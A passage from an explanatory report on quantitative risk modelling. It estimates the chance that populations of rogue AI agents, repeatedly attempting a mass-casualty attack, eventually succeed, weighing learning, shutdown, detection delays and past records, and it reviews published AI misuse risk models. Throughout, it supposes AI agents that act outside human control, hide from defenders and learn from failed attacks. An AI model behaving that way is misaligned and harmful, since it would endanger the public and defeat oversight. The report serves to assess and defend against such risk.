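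Agents can also spread mistakes through shared notes. If one agent blames a failure on the wrong cause and records it as fact, every later copy may avoid an approach that would have worked or repeat one that can't. Sharing experience therefore improves attempts on average but also makes them fail together more often.

Agents can also practise the digital steps without attempting an attack. This practice raises p1, the chance that the first attempt succeeds. If the estimate of p1 already includes this effect, including it in *b* as well would count it twice. The learning left for *b* would then mostly be what the agents could learn only by trying the whole plan, for which feedback is slowest.

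No data set measures *b* for attempts at a catastrophe. Agents are likely to learn little from a failed attempt, so a range from slightly below zero to 0.5 seems reasonable for whole attempts by sub-frontier agents, with 1 as a stress test. For most such populations, getting better models from outside would probably raise *p* more than learning from their own failures would.

When a population of agents learns from its failures, it stores that experience in files, which defenders can delete, unlike the memories of a human group. Wiping the agents' shared memory after every 100 attempts would have the same effect as splitting the population into ten groups that never communicate. With a *b* of 1, this would reduce the risk over 1,000 attempts from 99% to 40% without shutting down any agents. It works only if the defenders find every copy of the files, which are even easier to copy than the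 agents.

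## Checking the estimate against a record without success

Any estimate of *p* has to fit the record of past attempts. If attackers have tried hundreds of times and never succeeded, each attempt is unlikely to have had a 10% chance of success. But a run of failures rules out less than people tend to think, especially when many more attempts are to come.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose attackers have made 300 independent attempts and failed every time. If *p* were 5%, the chance of that happening would be about one in five million. If *p* were 1%, it would be 4.9%, which is unlikely but not absurd. Statisticians often draw the line at 5% and reject any value of *p* that would make the record less likely than that. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives an *np* of about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. So after *n* failures and no successes:

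upper limit on p, at 95% confidence ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatality, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) recount in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. The rule works well for more than about 30 attempts. For fewer, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

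After 300 failures, *p* could still be 1%, in which case the chance of at least one success in the next 300 attempts would be 95%. The same problem arises with a record of any length, because the highest *p* that the rule allows would usually produce a success over that many attempts.

The upper limit is not an estimate of *p*, though. Winkler and colleagues discuss an example from the 1983 paper, in which a dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new dye, 12 times the known risk of the old one, but that is no reason to think the new dye is 12 times as dangerous. When Winkler and colleagues started from a belief based on the old dye and updated it with the 167 patients, their average estimate was 0.022% and their upper limit was 0.11%.

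They also show how a cautious estimate of one input can make a risk look too low. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. When they used the rule of three to estimate the test's false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder came out at 1.8%. With their best estimate of that rate, it was 5.3%.

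The same mistake is easy to make with the shutdown chance, *h*. If 30 failed attempts have led to no shutdown, the upper limit on *h* is about 10%. Using that limit with a *p* of 0.001 gives a 1% chance that the agents ever succeed, which is the most optimistic answer consistent with the record.

### How long the record has to be

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long safety-critical software must run without failing before anyone can rely on it. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, they derived a simple answer. If the software has run for a time t0 without failing, the chance that it fails within a further time *t* is t/(t0 + t). The same formula gives the chance of a catastrophe after a period of failed attempts, if the attempts continue at the same rate:

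| Forecast period compared with the record | Chance of a success, starting from ignorance | Highest chance the rule of three allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as long | 91% | almost 100% |
| The same length | 50% | 95% |
| A tenth as long | 9% | 26% |
| A hundredth as long | 1% | 3% |

The record would have to be about 300 times as long as the forecast period to bring the last column down to 1%. A ten-year forecast would need a record of about 3,000 years, and no record of attacks will be that long.

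The middle column also depends on how "ignorance" is represented. Statisticians have several standard ways to do this, and Winkler and colleagues found that they give very different answers when the event has never happened. Under another common choice, the 50% in the table would be 29%. The observer's starting beliefs therefore matter a great deal, and Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a short record can give strong assurance only to someone who already had strong grounds for it. It would take about three million failures to confirm Mueller's generous estimate of one in 1,048,576 at 95% confidence. Someone who believes that figure after a few hundred failures does so almost entirely because of the 20 barriers.

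Evidence that the approach may be impossible helps much more. Rushby and colleagues describe how to combine such evidence with a clean record by assuming whichever value of the system's failure rate gives the worst forecast. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agents' approach is workable, and nobody knows how often it would succeed. Without a record, the risk could be as high as 10%. If the agents have already tried without success for as long as the forecast period, the risk is at most 2.6%. If the forecast period is ten times as long as the record, the limit is 7.3%.

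These calculations hold only if the attempts test the same approach and otherwise fail independently. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who suspects that software tests are not independent. A very long run of clean results makes it more plausible that the software has no faults, but also that the tests repeat one another. If faultless software isn't a possibility, further clean results can eventually make the assessor less confident in the software. Likewise, a thousand failures by copies of one model following one plan may provide little more evidence than a single failure, and they provide almost none about a different plan.

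### Twenty years without nuclear terrorism

The forecasts of nuclear terrorism from the 2000s are now old enough to check. No terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb in the twenty years since Bunn published his model. The table shows how likely that silence was under different yearly risks:

| Yearly risk | Chance of twenty years without an attack |
|---|---|
| 10% (Buffett's example) | 12% |
| 6.9% (Allison's better-than-even odds over a decade) | 24% |
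| 3.4% (Bunn) | 50% |
| 1% | 82% |
| Close to zero (Mueller) | almost 100% |

The second column also gives the factor by which the years without an attack should multiply the odds of each figure against a near-zero one. Someone who in 2006 thought Bunn's 3.4% a year and a near-zero risk equally likely should now give Bunn's figure a one-in-three chance. Their estimated chance of an attack in the next ten years falls from about 15% to 10%. Rejecting Bunn's figure at the 95% level would take about 87 years without an attack.

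Allison forecast in a 2004 book that without major new preventive action, a nuclear terrorist attack somewhere in the world in the next decade was more likely than not. He bet $51 against his colleagues' $49 that it would happen by the end of 2014, and lost. In his 2018 article *Nuclear Terrorism: Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?*, he looked back on that forecast and put the chance of an attack before the end of 2024 at 51% or higher, but no attack happened by then either.

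The book claimed that an attack was both inevitable and preventable, and critics objected that it couldn't be both. Allison credits Warren Buffett with the best reply. At a yearly risk of 10%, the chance of going 50 years without an attack is 0.5%, but cutting the yearly risk to 1% raises that chance to 60.5%. An attack can therefore be nearly inevitable if the risk stays high and still be avoidable if the risk is reduced. This arithmetic resolves the objection, but it isn't evidence that the yearly risk was ever 10%.

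Allison defended his 2004 estimate by comparing it to a coin with a 51% chance of landing heads. One tail shows very little about such a coin, and two in a row would happen about a quarter of the time. He wrote that it would take a lifetime of decades without an attack to prove him wrong. That is roughly right, since rejecting his estimate at the usual 5% level would take five decades without an attack. But a shorter quiet period can still make the estimate much less likely. Someone who started with even odds between Allison's figure and a near-zero risk should give his figure only about a 19% chance after two quiet decades.

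Allison's title offers two explanations for the absence of a successful attack. Either the world was lucky, or preventive work lowered the risk. Plenty of evidence supports the second. The United States and its allies killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders, and the number of countries with material usable in a nuclear weapon fell from 38 in 2009 to 24 in 2016. But he lists North Korea's growing arsenal and the collapse of nuclear security cooperation between the United States and Russia as factors that raised the risk. A third explanation, which his title leaves out, is that the risk was never as high as he thought.

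The 2004 forecast can't settle this, because it applied only if governments did not do much more, and they did. The 2018 forecast is a cleaner test because Allison made it after considering all the changes and attached no such condition. It started from the end of 2017, with seven years left in the forecast period, so a 51% chance meant a yearly risk of nearly 10%, higher than the 2004 forecast implied.

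A record without a successful attack is much stronger evidence against forecasts that confidently predicted one. According to Allison, anyone in late 2001 who offered to bet that the United States would have no terrorist attack killing more than 100 people in the next 16 years could have got odds of a thousand to one. If those odds reflected what people really believed, the absence of such an attack since then was strong evidence that they had misjudged the threat. Allison himself doubts that analysts understand it well.

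### Estimating a rare attack from smaller ones

When an event has never happened, or has happened only once, smaller events of the same kind can help estimate its probability. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used them to estimate how likely an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 had been. Their main source was a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They set the threshold at 2,749 deaths, the number reported for New York, and removed that attack from the data so that it couldn't influence the estimate.

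The method rests on a regularity in the death tolls. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, the share that killed at least *x* falls roughly as a power of *x*:

share of these attacks that kill at least x = (x/10)^(−1.4)

For 2,749 deaths, this gives about one in 2,600. There were 994 attacks with at least ten deaths, so *np* is 0.38. The formula for independent attempts then gives a 32% chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths in the 40 years.

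That calculation treats the exponent as known. To allow for uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard drew 10,000 random samples from the recorded attacks, fitted a new curve to each and averaged the resulting probabilities. They also tried two other curves, a stretched exponential and a log-normal, which fall faster than a power law for very large attacks:

| Curve fitted to the deadliest attacks | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
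|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law from ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The data couldn't show which curve was right, so they reported a range of 11–35%. A second database, which defines terrorism more broadly, gave 53%. They concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier, and every version of the estimate supports this. The exact probability is much less certain, because equally plausible curves give estimates that differ by a factor of three.

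The estimates would probably disagree more at a higher threshold. At 10,000 deaths, the simple power-law calculation gives about 6% instead of 32%, but no attack in the database came close to that size, and the other curves drop faster the further they extend beyond the data.

Even the intervals may be too narrow. In a published discussion of the paper, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the true probability. In four of six tests, the 90% intervals contained it about as often as they should. In the other two, they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time.

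Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another such attack between 2012 and 2021. With about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, as in 2007, the three types of curve gave 19–46%. With 400 a year they gave 4–12%, and with 10,000 a year they gave 64–94%. The forecast therefore depended even more on the number of attacks than on the choice of curve. At the 2007 rate, all three curves made it more likely than not that the decade would pass without such an attack, so that outcome could do little to distinguish between them.

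The method assumes that one unchanging process produces attacks of all sizes. It also uses only attacks that killed somebody, so the data exclude plots that the police stopped. The result is therefore a chance per deadly attack, given the counterterrorism of the time, rather than per attempt.

### How records mislead

Authorities can easily miss failed attempts, though they would certainly notice a catastrophe. Suppose they know about only 30 of 300 failed attempts. The rule of three gives an upper limit on *p* of 10% from the known attempts and 1% from all of them. The undercount doesn't matter if the estimator also forecasts only the attempts that will become known, because the two errors cancel out. But if the forecast covers 30 future attempts of every kind, the 10% limit gives a cumulative risk of up to about 95%, while the correct 1% limit gives up to 26%.

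Hidden attempts may also differ from known ones. Bunn notes that no known case of stolen bomb material appears to have involved a real buyer, but that competent thieves with buyers may be the ones who never get caught. In that case, the known failures would make attackers look less capable than they are.

Counting events that were never serious attempts makes *n* too large. Many people have tried to sell worthless material as the makings of a nuclear bomb, but these frauds are not evidence that a genuine sale would fail. Other cases are disputed, such as the 1977 terrorist attack on an American base in Germany that held nuclear weapons. One published account argues that the attackers were trying to steal a weapon, but the base commander told Bunn that they would have brought a larger and more capable force for that. If only 30 of 300 recorded attempts had any chance of success, the upper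 limit on *p* is 10%, not 1%.

A record of near misses gives more information about *p* than a count of failures alone. Engineers who assess self-driving cars face a similar problem, because fatal accidents are so rare that proving safety by mileage alone would take an impractical number of miles. *CUBICS* (2026) describes methods that also use tests and near misses. An evaluator of attacks can do the same by recording how far each attempt got. If none of 300 attempts passed the first step, the chance of passing that step is probably below 1%, and *p* must be lower still because the later steps remain. If 30 of the 300 instead reached the last step and failed there, *p* could easily be close to 1%.

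The record may also come from conditions that no longer exist. White (2013), in another discussion of Clauset and Woodard's paper, gives the example of American presidents. A forecaster in 1864 who relied only on history would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years, because there had never been one. But three of the ten presidents between 1865 and 1901 were assassinated. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on the previous 40 years would have expected five assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was one.

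For AI agents, *p* would change mainly because models improve. Suppose agents make 100 attempts a year for ten years, all of which fail, while *p* doubles every year. If *p* were constant, a thousand failures would put it at no more than 0.3%. But the early attempts were so unlikely to succeed that their failure is only weak evidence about later ones, and *p* could be as high as 1.5% in the tenth year. It could then reach 3% in the eleventh, so the record is consistent with a 95% chance of catastrophe in that year alone.

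### The record for AI agents

With no known attempts by rogue AI agents, *n* is zero and the rule of three gives no limit on *p*. The absence of reports is also weak evidence that there have been no attempts. *Missing data as data* illustrates this with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report that they haven't been burgled, burglary must be rare, but the same answer from 10% of residents would show much less. Nobody has reports from anywhere near 99% of the computers on which a rogue agent might run.

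The agent incidents of 2026 can't fill the gap, because none was an attempt at mass killing. They are better evidence about particular steps, such as getting into other people's systems.

Tests of single steps provide some record, but it is often very short. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 earned no money in four runs, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 53%. Using upper limits like this one for every step of an event tree would overstate *p*, because the steps are very unlikely to all be at their limits at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism.

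For digital steps, researchers can run thousands of tests instead of four. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that cheaper computers had made very long software tests practical, and that the main doubt was now whether the test itself could be trusted. If an agent failed all of 3,000 attempts in a simulation, the upper limit on its chance of success there would be 0.1%. That limit holds only if the scoring recognises a success, and it applies to real systems only if the simulation resembles them.

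The estimated risk should go up after the first known attack attempt by a rogue population, even if the attempt fails. One failure rules out only values of *p* above 95%, but it would show that some agents are both free and inclined to attack, which until then had been an assumption.

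## One estimate worked from start to finish

Suppose a population of rogue agents makes 100 attempts a year for ten years, and each attempt has on average a one-in-10,000 chance of causing the catastrophe. All the inputs in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, and none is a forecast.

### The calculation in four steps

If the attempts are independent, *n* is 1,000 and *p* is 0.0001:

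1 − 0.9999^1,000 = 9.5%

Next, suppose there is only a 20% chance that the agents' approach can work at all. For the average *p* to stay at 0.0001, each attempt must have a 0.0005 chance of success if the approach is workable:

0.2 × (1 − 0.9995^1,000) = 0.2 × 39.4% = 7.9%

This correction is small because a thousand attempts at 0.0005 each are too few to bring the risk close to its ceiling of 20%.

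The third step adds a 1% chance that a failed attempt leads to a shutdown. If the approach is workable, the chance of success before shutdown is:

0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.9995 × 0.01) = 4.8%

The ten-year limit makes almost no difference here, because the campaign has about a one-in-38,000 chance of lasting all 1,000 attempts. Multiplying the unrounded figure by 0.2 gives 0.95%, or about 1%.

The last step adds learning, with a *b* of 0.5. If the approach is workable, the k-th attempt now succeeds with probability 0.0005 × √k. No simple formula covers learning and shutdown together, so the estimator has to go through the attempts one at a time. The chance that a particular attempt causes the catastrophe is the chance that the campaign reaches that attempt, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. For example, the agents have a 27% chance of reaching the hundredth attempt, which has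 a 0.5% chance of success.

Adding these chances gives about 17% for the first hundred attempts, 8% for the second hundred and 2% for all the rest, or 27% in total. Multiplying that total by 0.2 gives a cumulative probability of 5.4%.

The final figure is a little over half of the first, and a larger share of the risk comes early. With independent attempts, the risk is spread almost evenly over the decade. With all the corrections, 3.3 of the 5.4 percentage points fall in the first year, because by the end of that year the agents have usually succeeded or lost their chance to continue. The last step is somewhat pessimistic, because it uses 0.5, the top of the range that seems reasonable for whole attempts by sub-frontier agents.

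### Which input moves the result most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed. It also adds a possible delay between the failure that exposes the agents and the shutdown.

| Input | Value in the example | Range tried | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 10 to 1,000 | 3.3% to 5.4% |
| First attempt's chance, if workable | 0.0005 | 0.00005 to 0.005 | 0.8% to 14% |
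| Workability, *q* | 20% | 5% to 50% | 1.3% to 13% |
| Shutdown chance, *h* | 1% | 10% to 0.1% | 0.3% to 17% |
| Learning exponent, *b* | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.95% to 12% |
| Delay before shutdown | none | none to three months | 5.4% to 6.8% |

Varying the chance of shutdown changes the result most, by a factor of about 60. Varying the first attempt's chance of success over an equally wide range changes it by a factor of 17. The number of attempts hardly affects the result, as in the earlier calculations that included a chance of shutdown.

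This ranking applies only to this example. Without shutdown or learning, going from 10 attempts a year to 1,000 would raise the risk from 1% to 20%, so the number of attempts would be among the most important inputs. The ranking also depends on the range chosen for each input. Someone with good evidence that *h* lies between 0.5% and 2% would get a much narrower spread of risk estimates from varying it, and should probably work on the first attempt's chance of success instead.

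### How the corrections interact

Changing one input at a time hides the way the inputs affect one another. Here is the same case with different combinations of shutdown and learning:

| Shutdown chance | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 5.2% | 17% | 19% |
| 1% | 0.95% | 5.4% | 12% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Learning adds little to the risk if shutdown comes early. At a shutdown chance of 10%, the agents make only about ten attempts on average, and a *b* of 0.5 adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the risk. At 0.1%, the same learning adds about 12 points. Without shutdown, the faster learning in the last column adds nothing further, because the agents are already almost certain to succeed if their approach is workable.

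Shutdown does little to reduce the risk if detection is slow. Suppose the agents make 1,000 attempts a year and are shut down three months after the failure that triggers the shutdown, about as long as news of the Medicare breach took to reach the Australian prime minister's office. In those three months they make another 250 attempts and learn from all of them. Raising *h* from 1% to 10% then lowers the risk only from 17% to 15%, compared with a drop from 5.4% to 0.3% when shutdown is immediate.

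For these reasons, the size of each correction depends on which ones the estimator has already made. Learning raises the estimated risk from 0.95% to 5.4% if it is added after the correction for shutdown, but from 7.9% to 20% if it is added before. Working out each correction separately from the original 9.5% and multiplying them together would give 7.6% instead of 5.4%.

### A simulation in place of the formulas

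Once the estimate includes delays, a changing population or agents that switch plans, it is easier to simulate the campaign than to look for a formula. A simulation of this case would go as follows:

1. Draw a value for each uncertain input, such as *h* and *b*, from the range that the estimator considers plausible. Decide at random, with probability *q*, whether the approach is workable. Keep all of these fixed for the whole campaign.
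2. Run the first attempt, using a random number to decide whether it succeeds.
3. If it fails, use another random number to decide whether the failure leads to a shutdown, and if so, after how long.
4. Update whatever changes with time or experience, such as the next attempt's chance of success, and run the next attempt.
5. Stop at the first success, at the shutdown or after ten years, and record which it was.
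6. Repeat the whole procedure many times. The share of campaigns that end in success is the cumulative probability.

If the true answer is 5.4%, an estimate from 1,000 simulated campaigns will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of it, and an estimate from 100,000 will usually be within about 0.14. More repetitions reduce this random error but don't correct a bad guess about *h*.

The report should give a range as well as an average. To get the range, the estimator draws a set of inputs, finds the risk for that set from many campaigns, and repeats this with other sets. The nine combinations of non-zero *h* and *b* in the last table are a small version of this process. If all nine are equally likely, the average risk is 6.7%, and the individual results run from 0.1% to 19%. The report should also state the assumption that *q* is 20%, which affects all nine results equally.

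That average also assumes that *h* and *b* are unrelated, but they may be related. Agents running on a strong model might be good at both learning and hiding. If the fastest learners always have the lowest shutdown chance and the slowest learners the highest, the three remaining combinations average 8.1%. If the fastest learners are instead the easiest to catch, perhaps because they take more risks to get feedback, the average is 3.8%. The simulation should draw related inputs together, and whoever makes the estimate has to specify whether the correlation is positive or negative.

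### Published models of AI risk

Researchers have begun to publish models that multiply the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm each success does. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which presents one such model, reports that few risk models for AI's cyber capabilities have been published. The most detailed models concern people who misuse AI rather than rogue agents, but building them raises the same problems.

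*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method of SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies that method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, it estimates the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

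The researchers first estimated these quantities for a world without useful AI, using incident data, case studies and expert review. They then asked how much the numbers would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks in two cybersecurity tests. For one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine human experts answered, discussed their answers and answered again. This took so much of the experts' time that for the other eight scenarios the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different security experts.

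On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

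The SaferAI models include some correlation. The chance of success at each step is conditional on the previous step, and each run of the simulation takes all its inputs from a single expert, so an expert's pessimism about one input carries over to the rest. But the models leave out the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, even though Murray and colleagues expect an easier attack to attract more people. If both quantities are equally likely to be 50% above or 50% below their averages, and always move together, the expected number of successes is 25% higher than the product of the averages.

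Correlation between attempts doesn't change the main output, expected damage per year, but it would matter a great deal in calculating the chance of at least one catastrophe from the same inputs.

The models leave out defenders' responses and any learning from one attempt to the next. Both omissions are easier to justify because the models cover a single year with fixed inputs, but in the worked example the corrections already matter within the first year. Murray and colleagues leave out defenders' responses because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster, and they say the models could be extended to include those responses.

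The other prominent model comes from GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the chance that an individual or group of up to five people deliberately causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He multiplied the number of people with a given level of education by the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who could overcome the practical obstacles and the share who would try in a given year. He then multiplied the result by the chance that a release starts an epidemic and by the likely number of deaths.

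His inputs came from case studies, interviews, a survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records, and comparisons with other rare events. For example, he looked at mass shootings and plots to assassinate American presidents when judging how often people might try. He put the yearly risk at 0.15%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI made many more people capable of an attack, and nobody added new safeguards, the figure would rise to about 1%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%.

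Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the estimates and gave their own. Their median figures were similar, at 0.1% and 0.6%. But they had first read a draft with Righetti's numbers and reasoning, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be.

If people who would fail are as likely to try as people who would succeed, his central inputs for the world without such AI imply about 2.6 attempts a year, each with roughly a one-in-1,500 chance of starting an epidemic. This gives a risk of about 0.17% a year, close to his published figure, and 1.7% over ten years. With so few attempts, correcting for learning or crackdowns would change little. The top of his range for stronger AI is 13% a year. Ten years at that rate would bring the risk to about 75%, and the corrections would then matter.

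Righetti accounts for some of the correlation between ability and likelihood of trying by treating people with doctorates in laboratory biology as higher on both. He also shows how two changes can reinforce each other. For people with science degrees, expected deaths stay below 33,000 a year if either the laboratory success rate rises to 10% or the share who try rises to one in a million, but exceed 100,000 if both do.

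His model has no term for the response to a failed attack. Persistence affects the laboratory success rate, since people who keep trying are more likely to master the work, but one attacker's failure has no effect on the next attacker. He discusses copycat attacks and waves of terrorism, but the formula doesn't include them.

Models across the field still handle correlation and feedback poorly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current models assume independent inputs, usually without good reason. Dropping that assumption takes a lot of work, because a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related. The networks SaferAI uses also can't represent feedback, such as a crackdown that changes the attackers' next move, unless someone extends them. An attempt-by-attempt simulation handles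 feedback easily, but it needs values for *h* and *b*, for which there is hardly any data.

### Errors a reviewer should look for

Some errors show up when the reviewer runs the model with different settings, while others require going back to the sources.

- Turn the corrections off. With a *q* of 100%, no shutdown, no learning and a *p* of 0.0001, a model of the worked example must return 9.5%. With a *q* of 20%, no setting of the other inputs should push the risk above 20%.

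- Check how often the simulation draws the shared unknowns. If it decides afresh at every attempt whether the approach is workable, the attempts become independent again, and the 5.4% turns into 7.8%. The code will run without any sign of trouble.

- Be suspicious of a one-year figure that someone has extended to a decade. The worked example has a 3.3% risk in its first year. Assuming the same risk in each of ten years gives 29%, more than five times the right answer.

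- Find the highest chance of success that any attempt reaches. With a *b* of 1, the thousandth attempt in the example would have a 50% chance of causing a mass-casualty event, up from one in 2,000 at the start. An estimator who didn't intend that needs a limit on *p*.

- Look for averages in place of ranges. If *h* is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the average risk in the example is 7.5%. Putting the average *h* of 3.7% into the model gives 1.1%.

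- Ask whether a change in the result comes from a change in the spread of an input. In two of SaferAI's scenarios, today's AI appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues trace this partly to the simulated experts, who gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. Cutting off the long upper end of a range lowers its average, even if the expert's best guess stays the same.

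- Confirm that "attempt" means the same thing in every input. Righetti counts people who put in at least a month of effort. Combining his chance of success with a count of everyone who ever looked into the idea would greatly exaggerate the risk.

- Recalculate the total from the published inputs, and check what each label means. Righetti's summary table labels one row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but his calculation uses those figures as the share who succeed. Taking the label literally leaves the total at about 0.17% a year, by coincidence. But it halves the share of the risk that comes from people with doctorates, from 70% to 36%, which could send safeguards to the wrong place.

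- Ask what the estimate predicts that people could observe before any catastrophe. In the worked example, there is only about a 12% chance that two years pass with neither a success nor a shutdown. If agents had been making 100 attempts a year for that long and neither had happened, the estimator should suspect that *h* is lower than 1%, which would make the later years more dangerous than the example suggests.
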